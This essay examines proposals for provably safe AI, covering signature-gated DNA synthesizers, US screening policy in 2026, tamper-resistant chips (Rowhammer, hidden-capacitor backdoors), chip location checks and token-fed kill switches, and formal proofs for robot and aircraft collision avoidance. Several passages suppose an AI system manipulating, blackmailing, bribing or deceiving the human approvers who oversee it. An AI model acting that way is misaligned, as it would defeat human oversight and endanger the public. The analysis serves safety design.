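Before he wrote about boards, Omohundro had argued for keeping people out of such decisions. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, he said that "we don't want humans in the loop here". His reasons were that people are slower than AI systems and that anyone who approves something important becomes a target, because an AGI could manipulate, threaten, blackmail or bribe them. He expected the first machine-checkable rules to be today's human rules in coded form, with more refined ones to follow.

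The biosafety board brings those people back into the process. People could approve common sequences calmly in advance, and the machine could then check orders against that list without asking anyone, which would partly reconcile the two positions. But new research needs new rulings, and an attacker with a new sequence would go to the people whom Omohundro wanted to protect from pressure.

Cryptography can make the board harder to corrupt. The board could split its signing power so that five of nine members have to approve each message. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any given member, and the chances are independent, then the chance of corrupting at least five is about 0.09%. But the chances probably aren't independent if the attacker is persuasive. A false but convincing dossier that fools one expert may well fool the other eight, in which case requiring five approvals gives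 little more protection than requiring one.

The board will also make honest mistakes. If it signs a sequence and later learns that the sequence is dangerous, the signature remains mathematically valid. Expiry dates and a list of withdrawn approvals limit the damage, though neither affects DNA that has already been made. To consult the list, the machine needs a network connection or regular updates. The theorem then becomes "no synthesis without a signature that the board had not withdrawn at the last update", and someone has to decide how old an update may be. Requiring frequent updates spreads corrections quickly but makes a machine unusable when its connection fails.

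Wrong refusals are less dramatic but probably far more common. Suppose that one order in a million is malicious and the board wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It then turns away about 10,000 legitimate orders for each attack it might stop. This could still be worthwhile if the attack would start a pandemic, but wrong refusals can do more than financial harm. At the start of an outbreak, a vaccine laboratory needs pieces of a virus that nobody had seen a month earlier. Those pieces would not be on any approved list, and a cautious reviewer would have good reason to hesitate.

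People who work on DNA security take this drawback seriously. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, one of which is to keep genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. Even the much lighter checks that suppliers run now are a burden. Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. An allowlist would cause many more delays, giving customers more reason to buy from a supplier without one.

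### How suppliers screen orders now

Most screening today flags suspect sequences rather than permitting only approved ones. The supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and an order that resembles nothing in the database goes ahead. If something does match, Gammack explains, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies built this system themselves. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 with a common protocol, which they updated in 2017.

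People had to write the rule for what counts as a match. Under the United States' 2024 framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarizes it, suppliers examined each stretch of 200 letters within an order. A 1,000-letter gene contains 801 overlapping stretches of that length. A stretch counted as a "sequence of concern" if its best match was a sequence from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an identical stretch also occurred in an unregulated organism. This exception makes sense because harmless microbes share a good deal of DNA with their dangerous relatives. Suppliers could also set aside matches that posed no known risk.

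A programmer could prove that software applies this rule correctly, as with the signature rule. But a blocklist lets through a sequence that nobody has considered, while an allowlist stops it, which is the allowlist's main advantage against new threats. The Hindustan Times article also reports that in October 2025 another study in *Science* found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests, and that screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared.

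American regulators had planned to deal with unfamiliar dangers by requiring suppliers to screen for what a sequence does. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on October 2 that from October 13 suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resembled something on a government list. The guidance meant to make this workable had not appeared. It may be hard to write because judging function, unlike checking for resemblance against a database, requires a model of what a sequence does in a living thing. The proof of harmlessness ran into difficulty because it needed the same model.

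Any rule applied to one order at a time also cannot determine what several orders make together. This includes an allowlist, unless the board considers what the customer already has.

SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service that Esvelt helped to found, comes closest to Omohundro's signatures. Its software checks orders against a list of hazards, and a laboratory with permission to work on one of them can have its order accepted by presenting a cryptographically signed exemption certificate. SecureDNA therefore requires a signature for only a small number of dangerous sequences, whereas Omohundro would require one for every sequence. This seems a sensible compromise, because experts spend their time on the orders most likely to matter and everyone else gets DNA without waiting, but the system lets through any danger that is missing from the list.

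### Benchtop machines and the rules at the end of 2026

A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesizer can make its own DNA without going through a supplier's checks. The 2024 framework would have asked manufacturers to build screening into these machines as a required step before synthesis, starting October 13, 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). On November 5, the White House replaced the framework with a new national policy.

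The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more letters with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

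The policy requires benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This rule has most of the features of Omohundro's gate, since the machine needs outside approval. But the approval comes from software that looks for known dangers, so the machine will still make nearly any sequence, and the policy doesn't require a mathematical proof that the refusal works.

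The gaps are mostly in who and what the policy covers. It does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money. Gronvall points out that it also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, since it encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time. The duties take effect in stages over 340 days. Esvelt also welcomes the policy and expects it to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work. Those officers would presumably be among the first candidates to staff an allowlist board.

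Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty to suppliers regardless of who their customers are. The Senate bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require companies to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The heads of the largest AI companies joined scientists and security experts in signing an *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, which the magazine GEN published. In mid-November, when neither bill had become law, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged Congress to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next session.

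The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. That incentive may not be enough, because ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and warns that customers could send their orders to whichever country has the weakest checks. A signature rule would have the same problem, and the problem would be worse if the rule blocked more orders than screening does.

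### Approval in place of a proof of harmlessness

Engineers could build a synthesizer that makes only sequences on an approved list. Proving that it requires a valid signature for every sequence takes a model of one small program, plus assumptions about cryptography and hardware that specialists know how to examine, whereas proving that a sequence is harmless would take a model of every body and every use. The signature requirement also holds up better than screening against a very intelligent opponent. Such an opponent may design a dangerous sequence that screening software fails to recognize, but would still need a valid signature to have it made.

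That last advantage holds only if the board reviews sequences more carefully than screening software does. A board facing thousands of requests would be tempted to run each one through a standard screening program and cryptographically sign whatever passes. The allowlist would then permit the same dangerous sequences that the blocklist misses. How much protection the design gives therefore depends on how much time the board's staff and budget allow for reviewing each unfamiliar sequence.

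A smaller gain is openness. One goal of Monrad and colleagues is to keep policies and disclosures uncertain enough that an attacker can't easily tell which supplier would let an order through. With gates that enforce an allowlist, everything could be public, including the code. An attacker who read the whole list would learn which sequences a board considered harmless, whereas a published list of dangerous sequences would show an attacker what to try to obtain.

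This move drops the claim that made the example striking. It replaces "provably safe for humans" with "provably approved by the people in charge", which is a very different promise to someone who lives near the laboratory. In the podcast, the host summarized the idea as a proof that a synthesizer won't print a specific dangerous sequence, and Omohundro agreed. That summary describes a blocklist, which is a third version of the claim.

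The approved list is still worth having if AI systems become able to design pathogens and order the parts, because they would need a group of people to approve a sequence before a synthesizer would make it. The list would do little to stop an AI system that is good at persuading or deceiving people, which is the kind of opponent Tegmark and Omohundro told their readers to assume.

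## The secure hardware that is meant to enforce the rules

The signature theorem for the synthesizer assumes that nobody replaces the biosafety board's public key or drives the pumps directly. But the synthesizer's owner can open it and could do either. Every gated machine in the proposal has this weakness, whether its rule concerns DNA, drones or AI programs. The advocates therefore need a chip that resists physical attack, and machines that cannot operate without it.

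### Keys, sensors and switches

Tegmark and Omohundro begin with parts that already exist, such as the secure enclave, a walled-off section of a chip that stores secret keys and does cryptographic work out of reach of the device's other software. Apple includes one in its products, including its watch, and Intel offers a similar feature called Software Guard Extensions. An enclave can also encrypt data and keep them in ordinary memory outside the enclave, so the protected part can stay small.

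The proposal adds sensors for conditions such as temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields. A contract specifies when the device should warn other devices of an attack and when it should automatically erase its keys, which is called zeroization. The devices form a network so that an attacker who defeats one would also have to stop the others from noticing.

When a request passes the enclave's check, the enclave turns on an enable signal. The motor, pump or processor should work only while that signal is on.

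Zeroization protects only things that can't be used without the erased key. If a chip stores an AI model in encrypted form, a thief who triggers the erasure can't decrypt the model. But a pump doesn't need a key to turn, so someone could erase every secret in a synthesizer and then connect its pumps to a new controller. Omohundro says the protection has to be part of the device's core operation, and the 2023 paper suggests fuses and other destructive parts that disable the hardware. It also proposes a physical counterpart of zeroization, which would destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials when someone breaks in.

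AI chips are easier to protect in this respect because the circuits that check the rule and the circuits that do the computing can be on the same piece of silicon. An attacker would then have to alter microscopic wiring, which is much harder than swapping a circuit board.

### What a proof about the chip covers

The theorem about the enclave's digital logic would be something like this:

For any sequence of inputs, the enable signal is on at a given clock tick only if the enclave has accepted a valid proof or signature for the action waiting at that tick.

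A prover can establish this by induction, showing that the statement is true when the power comes on and that if it is true at one tick, it is also true at the next. This avoids checking the chip's possible states one by one, which would be hopeless even for a tiny circuit. A circuit with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Chip companies already prove properties of parts of their designs. An industry commenter on Dickson's essay wrote that one recent proof, of a division circuit, took a computer seven and a half hours, and that engineers still rely on simulated tests for whole chips. Omohundro replied that current tools mostly search through a circuit's states and use little mathematics. He expects AI provers to formalize engineers' existing reasons for thinking that a whole chip works. An enclave is also far smaller than a complete processor. A full proof of its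 logic seems more likely to succeed than anything else in the hardware proposal.

The machine is safe only if three other things are true:

- The factory built the chip as drawn, and its circuits go on behaving like the digital description.
- The actuator (the motor, pump or other part that does the work) cannot run without the enable signal.
- The sensors notice every attack in the adversary class early enough for the enclave to erase its keys.

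A proof about the logic takes all three as premises. Omohundro writes that one can add any belief to the axioms and prove things from it, but a false axiom can invalidate every guarantee that depends on it. He recommends making as few unproven assumptions as possible and testing them in many settings.

### Sensors that miss attacks, and sensors that report too many

The 2023 paper lists provable models of tamper detection and provably valid sensors among its challenge problems, and doesn't claim to have solved tamper detection. It sets two different standards for tamper detection. It first says the design should ideally be safe against "specified levels of attack", but a few sentences later it aims to prove that the device detects "every physically possible attack".

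The first standard is a normal engineering goal. A manufacturer could specify the tools and time an attacker has, and then show that the sensors respond to whatever those tools can do. The second would require accounting for everything that anyone could do to a chip, which resembles the demand to consider every possible use of a DNA sequence. Omohundro's later comments refer to a specified class of adversaries, so he seems to have settled on the first.

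Sensors can fail or give false readings. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that an attacker might take over a camera and alter its video, and suggest comparing several sensors. They also cite John von Neumann's lectures on building reliable systems from unreliable components. For example, if each of three detectors fails with probability p, independently of the others, a majority vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million.

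An intelligent attacker would look for a disturbance that affects all three detectors at once, and the multiplication does not apply to such a disturbance. The paper lists extending von Neumann's idea from accidents to deliberate attacks as another open problem.

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated secure enclaves from major chip makers, some of whom replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. That reply is reasonable for ordinary customers. Another commenter under Dickson's essay said today's enclaves are probably good enough because few people face a truly determined adversary. A phone's owner also wants the enclave to work, whereas the owner of a smuggled AI chip wants the enclave to fail, can keep the chip on a bench for years, and may have spare copies to practise on. So the proposal needs hardware that can resist its own buyer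 and is much stronger than the products it cites.

More sensitive sensors would help, but they would also cause more false alarms. Suppose that each chip in a fleet of 100,000 wrongly erases its keys once every ten years on average. About 27 chips a day would then stop working, each until someone restored its keys. An attacker could also set off the alarms on purpose to stop legitimate owners from using their own machines. The paper concedes that self-destruction "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector" in this way.

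Its authors think the trade is usually worthwhile because destructive parts reduce the reward for a physical attack. That is true for thieves, who want a working device, but a saboteur may be happy with a broken one. The difference hardly matters for a DNA synthesizer, which is safe when it stops, but it matters a great deal for a hospital's computers.

Networking the devices doesn't remove this problem. If one report of tampering shuts down the neighbours, a single compromised device can disable them all. If the devices treat silence as a sign of attack, an ordinary network failure also shuts them down, but if they don't, an attacker can cut the cable before tampering. Someone has to choose between these risks before anyone can write the contract.

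### Rowhammer

Omohundro himself gave a good example of how a false physical assumption defeats a proof. Engineers describe a chip as a stack of models. The top model describes ones and zeros, the next describes the physical layout of the circuits, and the one below that describes the electric fields and materials. A designer who follows the factory's rules can usually ignore the lower models, because the finished circuit will behave like its digital description.

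A memory cell stores its value as a tiny electric charge, and repeatedly using some cells can disturb the charge in nearby ones until a one becomes a zero or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, is missing from the digital description of memory, in which a location keeps its value until a program writes to it. An attacker can use Rowhammer to change memory they aren't allowed to access, and can extract cryptographic keys this way.

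Suppose someone has proved that one program can never alter another's data. The proof relies on the premise that memory keeps its value until a program writes to it. That premise is false for this memory, so the conclusion can fail even if every step is valid and the checker is perfect. If the altered bit recorded whether a signature passed, the gate would open for an unsigned request. An enclave can lower this particular risk by keeping such bits in its own internal memory.

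Omohundro says that attackers are beating the people who design fixes, and that the problem has become worse as memory has become denser. He would prefer chips that provably implement their digital description. For the faulty memory already in use, he proposes formally modeling the electrical effect and proving which patterns of use cause errors. AI systems would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns.

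A simplified version of the result he wants would be:

If no row of memory cells is used more than N times between refreshes, then no bit changes unless a program writes to it.

A refresh is the regular recharging that this type of memory needs. Formal methods can check whether a program stays below N, because that is a property of its code. Attackers would not voluntarily rewrite their programs to meet this limit, but a machine that accepts only proof-carrying code could refuse to run them. N would have to come at least partly from measurement, since memory chips vary. A cautious engineer would set it well below the lowest value that ever caused an error, which would slow some programs down.

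This is a good plan for a known effect. Before the discovery of Rowhammer, nobody would have thought to include N in the theorem, and the next such effect may need a different condition. The hope in the 2023 paper is to approximate any physical system as a computation and bound the error. Such a bound covers only the physical effects in the model. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* applies here too, because someone still has to show that the electrical model leaves out nothing important.

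Even so, the chip is a much better candidate than the human body for a proof of this kind. Engineers choose its materials and layout, so they can add shielding, leave wide margins and avoid parts that are hard to analyse. Omohundro similarly says that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems to be verified.

### The machine in the proof and the machine on the bench

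The advocates say that anyone can check a proof with very little trust. Omohundro says that the user of a chip could check its proof "and not need to trust the design company". Dickson's fifth limitation, which would remain even if the physics were complete, asks how the user could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. The real circuit board may have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor that rereading the proof would not reveal.

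To compare the two, the user would need detailed plans, a lot of time and the ability to take the machine apart down to its smallest components. Such access would create its own security risks. Dickson concludes that guarantees about machines in use will require "intensive, continuous physical inspections".

Mahony (2022) shares this worry, although *A realistic view of formal verification* defends the effort to prove designs correct down to the silicon. He singles out the relationship between assured designs and manufactured objects as a possibly more subtle threat to that effort.

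The clearest example is an attack, cited by Tegmark and Omohundro, that adds a hidden capacitor, a component that stores charge, to a chip. Each use of a rare instruction adds charge to the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. The chip's digital description contains only ones and zeros, not the capacitor's gradual charging, so a proof about the intended design remains valid. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor too, because they are unlikely to use the instruction often enough to open it.

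Buyers can take apart a random sample of chips to check for alterations. If someone has altered 5% of a large batch, inspecting 100 chips gives a 99.4% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If someone has altered a single chip in a batch of 100,000, the chance is 0.1%. Sampling therefore works well against a corrupt factory that alters many chips but poorly against an attack on one particular customer. It also assumes that the inspector would recognize an alteration such as an extra capacitor.

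Dickson extends the argument to AI services on the internet, saying that a chatbot's user cannot know whether a proof matches the system they are using. This is too strong, because an enclave can sign a statement that identifies the program it is running, and a distant user can check the signature. This method is called remote attestation. The user doesn't have to trust the company that runs the service, but does have to trust the company that made the chip and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key.

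He may also overstate the need for continuous inspection. If an inspector examines a device before it receives its keys and then seals it, the tamper sensors are meant to detect any later interference, so a person would have to come back only when a sensor reported a problem or stopped responding. This works only if the sensors detect tampering reliably.

### Where the chain of trust begins

The advocates have a three-part reply to Dickson. Protected manufacture would put factories under provable contracts, so that nobody could add a component unnoticed. Provenance records would then follow each component. Discussing ship parts, Omohundro says that people could have "provably trustable data" about where components came from, how they were made and who has maintained them. Finally, what the 2023 paper calls design for transparency would make hardware easy to inspect and guarantee that the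 available instruments detect a certain level of interference.

These measures would make fraud considerably harder. Omohundro mentions that 420 Boeing jets were flying with defective parts. A signed record for every part would at least have identified who vouched for it. But a signature only shows which device or person made a statement, and the statement can be false. If a factory's camera misses the hidden capacitor, the record will contain an incorrect report with a valid signature.

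The records also depend on one another. To trust a chip, the buyer relies on the records of the machines that made it. Those machines contain chips and sensors from earlier factories, which would need records too. The first generation of this equipment was made before any provably compliant hardware existed, so no provable contract governed it.

In a comment under the post *Provably Safe AI*, one of the 2023 paper's authors wrote that mathematical proof and the laws of physics are the only two absolute guarantees, and that the aim is to build everything else on them. Neither can establish what is inside a particular sealed package, so the chain begins with people who inspect the first machines using ordinary instruments. Others have to decide whether to believe these inspectors, much as they have to decide who may sign approvals for DNA.

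The recipient of a program can check its proof themselves, without trusting whoever wrote it. But the checker has to run on a chip, which is a physical object that the recipient can't check in the same way.

Several rival countries could still make the first inspection more trustworthy by each examining the same equipment, or by buying equivalent chips from independent factories and comparing their outputs. An attacker would then have to corrupt all the inspectors or all the factories in the same way. This would justify a good deal of confidence, though the kind that comes from a well-run audit rather than a proof. Omohundro accepts something like this for the near term. He expects people to combine proven components in unproven ways during that period, and adds that every unproven aspect is a potential vulnerability.

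### Chips that stay in place, expire or need tokens

The 2023 paper lists several uses for such hardware in AI chips, each in a sentence or two. The rules for these uses are simple, so their specifications are much easier to write than a specification about harm. The uses rely on different assumptions about the world outside the chip.

A geofenced chip is allowed to operate only in certain places and measures its location with a GPS module. A proof can show that the chip runs only when the reported position is inside the permitted area, but not that the report is true. The report depends on faint satellite signals, which are hard to receive inside a data centre and which a nearby transmitter can imitate.

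A timed exchange of messages relies on a safer assumption, that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the time t until the answer arrives. The chip's distance from the server is at most ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An answer after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and one after 2 milliseconds means it is within 300. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

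This comes about as close as any of the examples to a guarantee from the laws of physics. It still depends on the signing key being only in that chip. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a small device near the server and move the chip anywhere. The server's clock and location also have to be right.

An expiring program, which the paper calls "mortal AI", does not run after a certain date. Its hardware contains a clock, and the logic can provably compare the clock's reading with the date. But if the owner can stop the clock or set it back, the program never expires. The chip could get signed time messages from outside, but then it would need a connection and a trustworthy time server. It could also count its own operations and stop after a fixed number. This requires a counter that nobody can reset instead of a clock, but it limits how much the program computes, not how long it remains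 available.

The third kind of chip stops unless it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. Tegmark and Omohundro credit this idea to Anthony Aguirre and compare it to breeding dangerous bacteria that die without a rare chemical. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator also has a kill switch, since cutting off the supply soon stops every AI system that depends on it.

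How soon a dangerous system stops depends on how long each token lasts. If tokens last an hour, the system could run for up to an hour after the regulator acts. One-minute tokens would shorten that delay, but each chip would need 1,440 of them a day, and a network failure lasting a few minutes would shut everything down. Expiry also requires a reliable clock. Without one, an owner could save up tokens while the regulator was still issuing them and use them later.

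The largest assumption is about the issuer, who must keep the issuing key secret, recognize when an AI system has become dangerous, and be willing to cut it off, perhaps along with many useful services. No theorem about the chip covers any of this. But a chip that needs tokens to keep running stops by default, so an issuer who has doubts can shut it down by not issuing more. That seems to be an advantage over a switch that someone has to press.

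### Locating chips in 2026

Location checks have come closest of these ideas to being used, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses how feasible these checks are, what they cost and how much they would help enforcement.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the bill would allow facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves to meet its tracking requirements. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip maker Nvidia, called those requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

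In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could of course track its chips. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, so the claim rests on his recollection. It is plausible, though, since the signal only has to identify a chip and show roughly where it is. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, signals from the chips are the hardest option to evade, and CSET found them to be the cheapest as well.

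On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still there. It is therefore combining electronic reports with physical inspection, roughly what Dickson said owners of proven hardware would have to do.

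The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that some have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. At the start of December, the Act was still a bill, and several lawmakers hoped to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill.

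The same article reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, so people in China can use the chips while the chips stay where they are allowed to be. Better location signals would not prevent this, because a rule about a chip's position doesn't restrict who logs in. This is a gap in Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that geofencing "could provably guarantee non-proliferation". A separate bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use.

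As Infobae notes, the Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not turn it off. Foster says that next year he will propose stricter rules, which would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This would be close to Aguirre's token-fed chip, with a government licence in place of the tokens.

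## Robots, drones and cars that must prove a movement safe

Omohundro wants the same protected hardware in robots and other machines that can hurt people. As he describes it, the proof would guarantee that a device operates only under the conditions in its contract, so it would show that the device is permitted to operate. The fifth gate in the bioterrorism scenario lets no drone fly "without a proof of safety", which requires proving that the flight itself is safe.

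Suppose a warehouse robot has a signed order to carry a pallet to the loading bay. A permission chip can verify that a supervisor approved the trip, but the supervisor didn't know that someone would be kneeling in the aisle. The supervisor also couldn't approve each movement, because a robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. A machine therefore has to check the movements, and it needs a rule that separates safe ones from dangerous ones. Researchers have found such a rule for collisions and proved it correct.

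### The stopping-distance theorem

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved that a wheeled robot following a certain rule never hits a stationary obstacle. Their model is a hybrid system, which combines a computer's separate decisions with the continuous motion between them. The model uses the robot's speed v, braking power b, maximum acceleration A and the maximum time ε between decisions.

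The robot may always brake. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance d from every obstacle satisfies

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake from its present speed. The second covers the worst case before the next decision, which is full acceleration for ε seconds. In that time the robot travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b), which is longer than v²/(2b) by (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2). Adding this extra braking distance and the distance travelled while accelerating to v²/(2b) gives the formula.

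The proof is an induction on the statement d > v²/(2b), which means the robot can still stop in time. The statement is true at the start, when the robot is at rest and not touching anything. If the robot brakes for t seconds, it uses up vt − bt²/2 of the gap, but its braking distance shrinks by the same amount, so the statement stays true. The rule lets the robot accelerate only when there is enough room to stop afterwards. On a curve, the robot is no farther from its starting point than it would be on a straight line, so the same gap is enough.

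Mitsch and colleagues did the proof in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which completed 85% of the steps in their proofs automatically. They left v, b, A and ε as symbols, so the result covers every robot of this type, and an engineer can put in the numbers later. For example, a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds may travel at up to 1.48 m/s in a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away. If the gap is 0.25 metres, as it might be in a doorway, the limit is 0.61 m/s.

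This method suits the kind of gate the advocates want because all the proving happens before the robot moves. A neural network can propose a movement, and a few lines of trusted code then put the current numbers into the inequality and either allow the movement or apply the brakes.

### A wet floor

For a robot with v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the required gap is 1 + 1.5 × 0.205, or about 1.31 metres. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², the required gap is 2 + 2 × 0.205, or 2.41 metres.

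If the robot still uses the dry-floor value of b, its braking rate, it may accelerate for a tenth of a second with an obstacle 1.31 metres ahead, then brake as hard as the wet floor allows and hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s. The theorem is still true, since it holds for every positive value of b. The engineer's value was correct for the dry floor but not for the wet one, and nothing in the proof could have revealed the mistake.

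A cautious engineer would use b = 1 everywhere. With the same 1.31-metre gap, the robot would then have to slow to about 1.42 m/s, which may be acceptable. But if spilled oil cut the braking to 0.2 m/s², the robot would need a gap of 11.2 metres at its original speed. Someone has to decide which floors the robot should expect, and any value of b, however low, could turn out to be false.

Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that b can be the minimum braking in the brakes' specification or the braking available on the current terrain. They also prove further versions of the theorem for robots that know their position or speed only approximately, or whose brakes deliver less than the controller commands. Each version needs a limit on the error. For instance, a robot that may be wrong about its position by up to 10 centimetres adds 10 centimetres to the gap. This doesn't help with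 an obstacle that the sensors miss completely, such as a glass door, because the robot never includes that obstacle in the inequality.

They also recommend a monitor that checks whether the change between successive sensor readings is possible under the model. If it is not, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. On the wet floor, the monitor would soon detect that the robot was slowing too little, but the robot would already be braking as hard as it could. The monitor would be more useful if the robot had braked earlier with nothing in front of it, because the robot could then have switched to a lower value of b in time.

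### Standing still when struck

A robot cannot promise never to collide with something that moves, because a person can walk into it while it is parked. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove something weaker, called passive safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot itself is moving. If V is the highest speed an obstacle can reach, the required gap becomes

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

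The distance is 3.03 metres for the robot on the dry floor and people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s. Within its speed limit, the obstacle may move in any direction and change course at any time.

A robot can satisfy passive safety by stopping directly in front of a forklift truck. Mitsch and colleagues note that this lets a robot "go kamikaze" by stopping where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. Their stricter standard, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to also leave enough room for the obstacle to stop. If the forklift is travelling at 3 m/s, and its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², the robot must leave an extra 6 metres. If the driver has that room and doesn't brake, the driver is to blame and the robot still counts as safe. Under a third standard, the robot is responsible only for what it can see, and whoever hits it from behind is at fault.

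Before the prover can start, people have to decide which of these standards a warehouse should adopt, which is a question about responsibility. The choice also affects how useful the robot is. Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot can cross an intersection, but only by assuming that the other vehicle never stops there, because a stopped vehicle could block the robot forever.

The standards cover only harm from collisions. A robot that blocks a fire exit still counts as passively safe, as does one that drops a box on somebody's foot, if the box is considered cargo rather than part of the robot.

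### Aircraft that follow advice

Ammann names passenger aviation among the fields where guaranteed safe AI already has uses or soon could. The verification of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows how much a safety proof can establish. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or not to do one of the two. It is designed to keep other aircraft out of a disc-shaped zone that extends 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically around the pilot's own.

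ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of precomputed scores. Checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). Researchers instead worked out safe regions, sets of positions and speeds from which given advice always prevents a near collision. The theorem applies when ACAS X gives advice that keeps the aircraft inside its safe region, but it does not show that ACAS X always gives such advice.

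*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes the simplest version of the theorem as

(init ∧ L⁻¹) → [((advisory; ?L⁻¹ ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

The condition L⁻¹ means that the current advice will keep the aircraft safe without any further advice, and "init" contains simple facts, such as that certain constants are not negative. The part in square brackets is a cycle in which the system either issues new advice that passes the L⁻¹ test or keeps the current advice, the pilot accelerates as advised, and both aircraft move. The star means that the cycle may repeat any number of times. If the conditions on the left are true at the start, the aircraft do not collide.

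The step "acc" includes the assumption that the pilot follows the advice. For most advice, the FAA assumes that the pilot accelerates towards the new climb rate at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. Suppose a pilot in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. At the minimum assumed acceleration, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. At half that acceleration, it gains only 62 feet in the same time and may still be in the intruder's path.

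A proof that assumes pilots comply doesn't cover flights on which they don't. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although an earlier system, TCAS, was giving both crews instructions. One crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb.

The first proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flew straight on at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that from certain regions the first pilot can avoid a collision whatever the second does, as long as the second aircraft's manoeuvres stay within set limits of sharpness. The theorem would be false without such limits, because a pilot can't reliably dodge a more agile aircraft. This is fairly encouraging progress, since the new theorem replaces an assumption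 that real aircraft break with a weaker one.

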